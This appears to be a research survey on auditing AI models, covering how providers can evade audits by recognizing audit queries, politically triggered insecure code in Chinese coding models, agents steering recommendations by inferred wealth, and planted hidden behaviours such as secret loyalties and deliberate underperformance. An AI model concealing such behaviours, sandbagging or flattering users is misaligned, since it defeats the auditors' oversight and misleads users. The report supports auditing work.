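*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that answers honestly during the audit and changes its model afterwards. The provider must keep giving the same answers to the audit questions, since the auditor could ask them again, but it can change its answers to all other questions. The auditor knows what type of model the provider uses and tries to pick questions whose answers limit how the provider can change the model later.

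This is possible with a simple model, because a few answers reveal a lot about the rest. But if a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the answers the auditor has seen don't constrain the others. Provably, no way of choosing questions can then beat random sampling, and random sampling doesn't achieve much either. If the auditor has tested 10 percent of each group, the provider can still move the gap across 90 percent of its possible range.

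In tests of four types of model on three small datasets, more flexible models generally left the provider more room for manipulation. Linear models left very little room on the two larger datasets. Decision trees and related models could fit almost any pattern on two of the three datasets, where the provider could move the gap across nearly its full range.

### From yes-or-no decisions to chatbots

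The single-source result applies to chatbots almost unchanged, because the proof doesn't depend on the answers being yes or no. It requires only that the provider can see the questions, knows the test, and has some set of answers that passes. A provider with a narrowly targeted rule has such answers, because it can switch the rule off for the auditor.

Researchers who study companies that sell access to other firms' models describe the same tactic. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest company could recognize well-known benchmark questions and answer them with the advertised model, while giving everyone else a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a company could also recognize specially constructed audit questions. The advice to keep questions private and make them look ordinary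 therefore applies to chatbots too.

The counting arguments also apply to language models if the auditor can turn each answer into a yes or no. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) did this by asking a language model whether online comments were toxic and comparing its decisions on comments about Christians and Muslims. An auditor could also record whether a chatbot refused a request or recommended a certain product. To hide a one-percentage-point difference in refusal rates between two groups of 200 questions, the provider must change two answers, just as it would with loan decisions.

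Many important features of an answer are harder to score, so the auditor and the provider may grade the same answer differently. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyzes how an auditor can still check a provider's claim about an average, such as the share of harmless answers. The method works only if the error the auditor wants to detect is more than twice the average disagreement. If the graders disagree about 3 percent of answers, the auditor can't reliably detect a false claim that is off by less than 6 points. The proof also assumes that the auditor can query the same model the claim describes, but a provider that recognizes auditors can prevent this.

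The check-query formula needs further adjustment because it assumes that a mismatch proves manipulation, but a chatbot's answers to the same question also vary by chance. Suppose an honest provider produces mismatches on 5 percent of check queries. An auditor with 20 check queries should then require at least four mismatches before raising an alarm, to keep false alarms below 5 percent. Under this rule, the chance of catching a provider that changed 80 of 400 answers falls from 99 percent to about 74 percent. For two changed answers, it falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent, hardly more than the rule's false alarm rate.

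Legitimate differences between accounts are a bigger problem for the two-source design. An auditor who compares answers from an audit interface with the answers real users get will find mismatches caused by memory, subscription plans and staged rollouts. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor needs to know how many of these mismatches to expect. Usually only the provider knows, but the proof about calibration shows that the auditor can't safely take that number from the provider. A specific list of differences, such as which plans get which model, is safer than an overall rate because the auditor can check each item or leave out the questions it affects.

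Allowing for more legitimate variation also makes a test weaker. *API-TAIL* shows how large this effect can be, even without personalization. It recalibrated two earlier tests for model substitution to accept the range of settings that honest companies use. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect that a cheaper model had answered a tenth of them.

The results about prior knowledge apply here more by analogy. An auditor can know the correct answer to a factual question, but a request for advice about an election or a career has no single correct answer. Honest chatbots vary widely on such requests, as honest models did on the harder classification tasks, so a provider has more room to hide a slant. Knowing the likely target may matter more than knowing correct answers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five auditing techniques all failed to find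 a loyalty trained into small language models when the auditors didn't know whom it served.

The 2024 result about flexible models is also only suggestive for chatbots. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues assume a fixed list of possible questions and a provider that must repeat its audited answers exactly, but chatbot providers change their models too often to meet the second assumption. Still, the extreme case in their proof fits chatbot providers fairly well. A provider can add a conditional rule on top of any model, so its honest answers to a thousand questions don't limit how it answers the next one.

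An oblivious audit would have to be redesigned to work on a personalized product. The provider can answer a fixed list of questions in advance only if the list includes everything that affects the answers, including the account, its history and the date. The auditor and provider could agree to add imaginary users to the list, but the provider would know that none of them were real. It could switch off the targeted rule for all of them, and the auditor would again need answers from real users to detect this.

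## Controlled experiments that change only the topic or the user profile

A paired test is a small controlled experiment in which a language model answers the same request with and without a suspicious detail. In a drug trial, by contrast, researchers have to compare different people because no patient can both take the drug and go without it. If nothing else differs between the two requests, the detail must have caused any difference in the model's answers that remains after enough repetitions.

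With N tasks, the estimated effect is

effect = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the share of bad answers to task i with the detail, and bᵢ is the share without it. The sign gives the direction of the effect. Subtracting task by task stops differences in difficulty from blurring the result, and repeating each task averages out the chance variation in the model's answers.

The detail that the experiment changes should be irrelevant to the task. A programmer might reasonably add privacy protections for a hospital, but code for processing a payment shouldn't become less secure because the customer is in Tibet.

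Researchers can download some models and run them on their own machines, where no provider can recognize them as auditors. The experiment then tests only the weights, not the router, memory store or filters of the finished product.

### Code for a customer in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. The security company combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of a one-line system prompt. The plain version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model, and used an AI judge to score the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

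DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 percent of the time with the plain prompt and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, but the increase calculated from its figures is 43 percent, or 8.2 percentage points.

The model also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes DeepSeek-R1 planned a full answer in its reasoning and then replied only with an apology. CrowdStrike ran the raw model, so these refusals came from the weights, not from an output filter.

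In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web app, using a prompt with several sensitive phrases about Uyghurs. One app had a sign-up form and an administrator's panel but no working authentication, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. Every repetition produced an app with severe flaws, and 35 percent of the apps stored passwords insecurely. Apps for a football fan club had much milder problems. The two prompts differ in too many ways to show which phrase mattered.

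In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of picking its worst results. The company gave a figure for one very specific setting in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or the rest of Tibet, and Uren assumed that the results for those places were less bad.

A rough calculation supports his doubt about the headline figure. Each setting had 250 answers, so if the answers are independent, the difference between 19 and 27.2 percent has a standard error of about 3.7 points. The rise is then 2.2 standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance about 1.5 percent of the time. Even if none of the 120 altered prompts had any effect, one or two should show such a rise.

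CrowdStrike also reported statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet in general. Those results could be much stronger evidence. Judging by the list of phrases, each place or group seems to have appeared in 12 settings, for a total of 3,000 answers. Comparing those with 3,000 matching answers that left out the place or group is enough to detect a rise of about three percentage points. CrowdStrike could have largely answered Uren's objection by publishing the rates behind these results.

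The judge's errors could also have created a difference. A human annotator checked 85 randomly chosen answers and found that the judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Errors that were equally common across all prompts would mostly make real differences harder to detect. But if the judge was more likely to label code vulnerable when it mentioned Tibet, that alone could produce a gap, and 85 answers spread over 121 settings are too few to rule this out.

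### Tests of newer models

In 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen ran a similar experiment on four newer Chinese models and one American model. According to its report, *What's in America's Code?*, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent when the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency. The scores for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by between 5 and 20 percent, the score for Kimi K2.5 did not change, and the score for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 18 percent. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* adds that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, so the results do not support a general claim that Chinese models write worse code.

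The comparison was between a US agency and no named customer, so it can't separate the effect of "United States" from the effect of "government". In some tests, Booz Allen also used longer descriptions of the user, which differed in even more ways. The American engineer worked on classified systems, followed named security standards and took pride in writing hardened code, while the neutral engineer had no background.

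Refusals also complicated the comparison. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. If a model refuses the riskiest tasks under one prompt and accepts them under another, the remaining answers no longer cover the same tasks for both prompts.

Booz Allen designed a better control for the refusals. It wrote pairs of requests that differed in the country, such as a tool for detecting the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon and one for detecting the Russian group Cozy Bear. A model that objects to this kind of work in general should refuse both. The firm reported that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That seems too strong, since its own chart of refusals on China-related tasks has no average above 80 percent. The pairs are still a good way to separate a political objection from ordinary caution.

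The most tightly controlled comparison comes from Hirundo, a company that edits AI models to remove unwanted behavior. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) describes how Hirundo had a version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service for storing users' private secrets thousands of times, changing only the customer's name. Hirundo then attacked the running apps instead of asking a judge to read the code, which removes the risk of a biased judge.

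Apps for a US defense contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese defense contractor. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read other users' secrets. Even when the model was told to write secure code, the US contractor's apps were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

Hirundo built 190 apps for each named customer, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many of them were hackable. If 50 percent of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, the US figure would be 59.5 percent, and the gap would be slightly smaller than its margin of error of about 10 points. If the Chinese figure were 70 percent, the US figure would be 83.3 percent, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. Hirundo, which sells a remedy for the problem, also tested only one kind of app.

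| Study | What changed in the prompt | How the researchers graded the code | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Customer, place or group | AI judge, with 85 answers checked by a person | 19% vulnerable at baseline, 27.2% for a control system in Tibet |
| Booz Allen | US federal agency or no customer | Several scoring methods | Up 130% for Qwen3-Coder, down 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Luria | US or Chinese defense contractor | Attacks on running apps | 19% more likely to be hackable for the US contractor |

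The three studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes, and they used different models and measures. Some Chinese models probably write weaker code for customers the Chinese government dislikes, but the effect of any particular phrase is much less certain.

### Whether anyone intended it

CrowdStrike wrote that it did not have enough information to determine the reason for the effect, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. But Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Politico that CrowdStrike's research showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security.

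Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably trained its model to treat some subjects as the Chinese Communist Party does. CrowdStrike suggested that the model might have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. This would be an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated ones.

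Hirundo's second experiment fits this explanation. Hirundo removed the model's political alignment from the weights and repeated the test, and all three gaps disappeared. This is good evidence that the political training and the weaker code are connected. But the gaps might also have disappeared if someone had planted them along with the political views, so the result doesn't show whether they were accidental or deliberate. Luria presents the study as the first proof that the behavior is in the weights, although CrowdStrike had already found its effect in a raw downloaded model.

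Some models display their reasoning, which offers a little more evidence. Booz Allen found that MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work, generated arguments for and against refusing, and then wrote the code with more errors than usual. The rule explains those arguments, but it contained no instruction to write bad code. According to Help Net Security, Booz Allen acknowledges that its evidence does not show a deliberate effort.

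Insecure code is equally easy to attack whether or not anyone meant to weaken it, so a customer has reason to worry in both cases. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in the behavior and security of Chinese models.

### Agents that recommend by wealth

A model's behavior can also depend on who is asking. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents recommend different purchases to rich and poor users who make the same request. They invented 32 users, all named Alex, to cover every combination of five attributes with two possible values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood.

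Each user asked for help choosing a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a PhD program in computer science. The agent could look up the user's profile, search a fixed catalog of 200 options and recommend five. The prices never changed, so the agent could affect what a user would pay only by recommending different options. The researchers tested 13 models in about 325,000 runs.

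Because the 32 users cover every combination, each of the 16 rich users can be paired with a poor user who is the same in the other four respects. The wealth gap is the average difference in recommended price across these 16 pairs. If wealth had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the researchers compared the actual average with the averages from all 65,536 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the 16 differences.

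Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with enough valid data. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, with price gaps of $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, had almost no gap, but it looked up the user's finances in only 30 percent of runs. GPT-5-nano found the financial information but made little use of it.

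No one told the models to consider wealth, so no conditional rule lay behind these differences.

Across the models, personal information raised the recommended flight price by $85 for rich users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones, a gap of $136. In a population with equal numbers of each, the average price would rise by only $17, so average prices would show little of the gap.

The agents could also work out a user's wealth from email. In some runs they had no profile, only an inbox of ten messages. A message titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned $847,000 in capital gains for a rich user and $31,400 in wages for a poor one. When the agents could read the whole inbox, the gap for flights was on average about a third as large as with the profile. When they could see only the subject lines, which were the same for rich and poor users, no model showed a significant gap, which suggests that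 the rest of the setup did not create the effect.

The gap was sometimes smaller when the model had more information. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap for flights was $248 when it could open two emails and $59 when it could open all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and with a limit of two it opened both financial emails in 97 percent of runs. The other emails may have weakened the effect of the financial information. A new test account with only a few facts in it could therefore give an auditor a different result than a real user's memory store would.

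### What blocking an attribute can show

The researchers also blocked one attribute at a time, as a privacy setting might. The monthly insurance gaps for five of the models were:

| Model | Full profile | Finances blocked | Employment blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $122 | −$14 | $171 |
| GPT-5 | $191 | −$1 | $210 |
| GPT-5-mini | $124 | $1 | $105 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $284 | −$9 | $317 |
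| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $217 | −$3 | $246 |

Blocking finances almost eliminated the gap, while blocking employment usually increased it. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that hiding a sensitive attribute is not enough, because agents can reconstruct it from related ones.

That may well be true of real users, but the blocking experiment doesn't test it. The researchers made the five attributes independent, so half of the invented executives were rich and half were poor. Once an agent could not see a user's finances, nothing else in the profile indicated whether the user was rich or poor, so the gap had to disappear. Among real people, a job title and an address reveal a lot about wealth. Testing whether agents use such clues would require profiles in which the attributes are correlated as they are in real life.

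The agents also didn't need a workaround when the researchers blocked employment, because the user's finances were still available. They may have just given the finances more weight. With only 32 users, some of the increases could also be due to chance.

### Harm or service

A higher price is not necessarily bad for the user. A rich traveler may want a direct flight in a better cabin, which a poor one may prefer not to be shown. A human travel agent who knew both clients might make the same guesses about what they want. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this and say that the price gap alone does not show whether anyone was worse off.

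The case is clearer when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, while the cheapest flight in the catalog cost $91. An agent that followed the instruction would average somewhat more than $91, since it had to recommend five flights, but the average would be the same for both groups. Gemini instead chose flights based on the budget it inferred for the user.

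The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. So Opus, which had the largest effect overall, mostly did what users asked when they stated a preference. Its $198 gap is an average over all four kinds of request, including one for the cheapest flight and one for a flight under $200, which suggests that the gap was considerably larger when users left the choice open. A numerical limit almost eliminated the gap for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

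The service argument is weaker when the agent doesn't disclose the tradeoff, because a user who never learns that a cheaper flight exists can't correct the agent's guess. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else, even when a rich user had asked for the cheapest option. The researchers also argue that someone who lets an agent read their email does not expect a message about a retirement account to influence a flight search.

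Recommending cheaper options can also have drawbacks. All the PhD applicants had the same undergraduate background, but the agents tended to recommend higher-ranked programs to rich applicants and fully funded programs to poor ones. Many poor applicants would want the funding, but others might have preferred to see the same list as everyone else and decide for themselves.

To find out which recommendations helped, researchers would have to ask real users or follow what happened to them. This study had no real users, and its sharp division between rich and poor probably makes the effect look larger than it would be among people with ordinary incomes. It also tested only one request, with a neutral system prompt. An instruction not to profile users might reduce the gap.

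### Searching for an unknown condition

The auditor has to choose what a paired test will vary. Covering every combination of five attributes with two possible values each requires 32 invented users, and 20 such attributes would require 1,048,576, before varying the topic, region or date. CrowdStrike tested Tibet and Falun Gong because they were obvious subjects to try with a Chinese model. If the model had treated customers in an unrelated industry worse, the experiment would have missed it unless that industry was also on the list.

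In blind auditing exercises, researchers plant a behavior in a model and measure how well auditors can find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 on a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. Tools that examine a model's internal activity can reveal such an objective, but outside users of a chatbot do not have them. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only send requests and read the answers failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

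People can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviors across 56 versions of a model and trained the versions not to disclose them. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped less, and the agent often failed to use what they revealed. On the versions hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across all tools. A more capable agent would probably do better, but real auditors would have a harder task because they wouldn't know there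 was exactly one behavior to find.

The agent may miss some behaviors because the models seldom show them, even under the right conditions. *AuditBench* also includes smaller models based on Qwen 3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of these before using them. Only seven clearly showed their documented behavior, meaning that it appeared in more than half of the model's answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than in the original model's answers.

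One of the 14 behaviors closely resembles a narrowly targeted change. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped. When the agent could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and from this the agent learned what to vary. It then compared the feedback given to people from different AI companies, a paired test it would otherwise have had little reason to try.

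This technique works only if the planted behavior is in the weights and the auditor can control the format of the conversation, which consumer chatbots don't normally allow. It can also fail when the auditor has that control. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors rarely found the planted loyalty, even after learning whom it favored.

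## Measurements of chatbots and model interfaces in use

Experiments with downloaded models and invented users don't show how the finished products treat real people. Several groups have measured products in use, and two of them checked whether testing through the API gives the same results as testing in the chat window.

### The API and the chat window

Wang and colleagues collected the answers between March 6 and May 24, 2026. They sent each question to the API and the chat window within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to occur between the two. The API led for all seven systems, by an average of 3.4 points, with leads ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking.

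That average combines very different gaps on the nine benchmarks. The largest was on a test of sycophancy, which uses posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Each post is paired with a version that reverses the moral roles, and a model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6 percent of these pairs through the API but only 44.2 percent in the chat window, where it was much more likely to side with whoever was asking. On the other eight benchmarks, its scores were lower in the chat window by an average of about 1.5 points.

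Model rankings also depended on whether the models were tested through the API or the chat window. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 versus 91.5 percent) but lower in the chat window (90.8 versus 93.9 percent). Across the benchmarks, the correlation between the API and chat rankings averaged only 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order.

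API customers can adjust how randomly a model chooses its words and how long it reasons. Wang and colleagues varied these settings on two benchmarks to try to reproduce the chat results. Changing the randomness never significantly affected accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning did so only for GPT 5.4 on a test of common sense, where accuracy changed by 2.2 points. Copying system prompts didn't close the accuracy gap either, so testers can't make the API reliably match the chatbot with the available controls.

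The researchers also switched off memory and chat history, so the gap doesn't include the effects of personalization. They couldn't rule out hidden A/B tests. As a partial check, they put the same 200 questions to three accounts with each provider, three times per account, and found no significant differences. The ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent. But three accounts are very few for this purpose. If a provider had switched on a flag for 20 percent of accounts, there would have been a 52 percent chance that all three were on the same side of the split.

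Products can also behave better than the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns from each of 14 opening prompts, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The researchers ran the same prompts through the API, using versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating its chat models. They tested two models both ways, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behavior, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful behavior, such as pushing back.

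ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the chat window, where it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed more harmful behavior in the chat window than through the API, though the gap was smaller. A tester using only the API would therefore have overestimated harmful behavior in the chat window for ChatGPT-4o and underestimated it for ChatGPT-5. One possible reason for the difference between interfaces is OpenAI's router, which can move sensitive conversations in the chat product to a reasoning model.

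The API results also changed over time. An earlier benchmark put the same 14 prompts to the ChatGPT-5 API in August 2025, and the responses showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In early October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The version's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, suggests that OpenAI updates it. Researchers who test the API and the chat window weeks apart could easily mistake such an update for a difference between the two.

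The study included only 14 conversations for each model and route. The two graders often disagreed, and their overall scores had a correlation of 0.52. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats on new accounts, so they couldn't test whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations makes the problem worse.

### Election questions from 160 real accounts

Whether API tests reflect what chatbot users see became a public dispute shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report on a study by Convovo, a research and design studio. Convovo used the API to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's model chose the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI replied that the test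 did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, describes an audit of the answers ChatGPT gave through 160 users' accounts between October 31 and November 3, the last days before the vote. The users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each user installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their account and recorded the answers. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

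The extension sent each question to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer on a scale from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory. Participants had told the researchers their own politics, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT.

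The repeated answers are needed because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. Suppose two answers to the same question, with the same settings, typically differ by 0.7 points. A study with one answer per setting would find a gap of about 0.7 points even if memory had no effect. Repeating the question lets the researchers measure this ordinary variation and subtract it:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

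The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale, and a difference that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance (p < 0.001). It is not entirely clear what the result measures, because the project's diagram gives the baseline as pairs of answers with the same memory setting, while its summary mentions only pairs without memory. If the baseline left out the pairs with memory, the result could partly mean that memory makes answers more variable, without moving them in any particular direction.

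Measuring direction separately avoids this problem, because random variation to the left and right tends to cancel out. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own side. The evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.05), but the result matters more for aggregate evaluation, because equal shifts among equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would cancel out in the average, as opposite effects do in an A/B test.

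The 0.10 figure is also an average. It could mean that almost everyone's answers moved slightly, or that one user in ten had answers that moved by a full standard deviation while the others' did not move. In two examples from the audit, the shift was far larger than the average. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer without memory. With memory, ChatGPT gave an answer rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

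The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for. Both came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory caused them. If memory made no difference, both would still come with memory on about a quarter of the time. Convovo's result was very different, probably in large part because Convovo had ordered the models to choose.

The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, as the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Memory had the strongest effect on questions about news. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), a short Nieman Lab item, quotes the project's finding that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. Few users would notice such a change, and those whose politics the answer suited would have no reason to complain.

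The Algorithms+Elections Project says these results are preliminary and may change. They are also uncertain because the judges, who did not know which answers used memory, could have guessed if an answer mentioned the user's job or family. The audit measured only the effect of memory, not of all personalization, because the model can often still see the user's full name and general location when memory is off.

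Real accounts gave the researchers the kind of independent second source that auditing theory calls for, but the researchers compared answers only within each account. This worked well for measuring memory, because each user's plan and feature flags were the same on both sides. It would also hide an account-wide rule, because the rule would affect answers with and without memory equally. Finding such a rule would require comparing accounts with each other and allowing for their legitimate differences.

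### What ChatGPT had stored about its users

The election audit did not show which stored facts changed the answers. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined the memories themselves, using chat histories from 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. The participants had requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it to research. The files recorded each time ChatGPT updated its memory, so the researchers could trace each update to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memory entries for 65 of the participants, about 32 each on average.

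The researchers detected explicit user requests for only 84 of these entries, or 4 percent. ChatGPT had created the rest without a detectable request. The researchers searched for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they would have missed requests phrased in other ways. The examples they list are all English, but at least 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The true share of requested memories may therefore be higher than 4 percent, but ChatGPT probably still created most of the entries without being asked.

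About 28 percent of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as a name or details of someone's finances. Seven percent contained data in the law's more sensitive categories, most often about health. Fifty-two percent described the user's state of mind, usually a wish or a goal. One entry recorded that a user feared failure, particularly when making major career decisions.

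OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7 percent) were sensitive. Even if all 84 requested entries were among them, about 60 sensitive entries were stored without a detectable request. These numbers are approximate because GPT-4o labeled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators 93 percent of the time on states of mind but only 74 percent of the time on the legal categories.

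Dash and colleagues conclude that 84 percent of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said, but they define this figure as the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history, and common words can match by accident. They also used a better test, asking GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the conversation. GPT-4o rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported, and 4 percent as unsupported. For instance, after one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the seemingly unsupported entries may have been correct, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

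A mistaken memory about a band is harmless, but the same process could record that someone holds a political view after they ask for help understanding it. ChatGPT might then use that memory in later answers. Dash and colleagues did not test how memories affect answers, so their data don't show how often this happens.

Their participants had all used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations, far more history than a new test account has. An auditor could once have copied a volunteer's saved memories into a test account, but this is now less reliable. According to Yildirim (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, users of the newer memory system, introduced in June 2026, can read a summary of what it holds, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not include everything ChatGPT uses to personalize its answers.

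### Watching an API for silent changes

Changes to the model itself are easier to monitor through APIs that return the logarithms of the model's highest token probabilities along with the text. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen word, since a small change to the model can shift a probability from 0.62 to 0.60 without changing what it writes.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a very cheap test. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the researchers repeat the request and take an average for each token. They then calculate

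S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens returned, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after a possible change. To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the two sets of replies together, split them at random many times and recalculate S for each split.

The team tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, was hard to detect with every method they tried. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods that analyze the answers' text.

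This kind of test could detect some narrowly targeted changes even if the tester doesn't know their subject. Fine-tuning a model to treat one topic differently usually alters weights that the model also uses for everything else, so the probabilities after "x" may change. A new sentence in a system prompt could also change them, even if it concerned only questions about an election. But the test would not reveal what had changed, and a routine software update could look the same as a hidden political instruction.

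Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 models on commercial APIs every hour for more than four months. Even with a high reporting threshold, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models they monitored. When they asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

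The method also has practical limits. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints (separately hosted versions of a model) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. A provider could recognize a request consisting only of "x" and keep its answer to that request constant. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which makes the test more expensive there. It did not apply this requirement on its own API.

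The test also does not cover changes in a chat product. Chauvin and colleagues cite the unauthorized edits to Grok's system prompt as a reason to monitor models, but those edits affected Grok on X. Requests to xAI's API presumably would not have included that prompt, so the test could have run hourly during the "white genocide" incident without detecting anything.

### How well API-TAIL detects a substitute

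Log probability tracking looks for a change over time. *API-TAIL*, the test for secretly substituted models, instead gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ measures how surprising the token at position t is to the advertised model, Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. An answer from the advertised model should usually have a score near zero, and one from a different model will often have a higher score.

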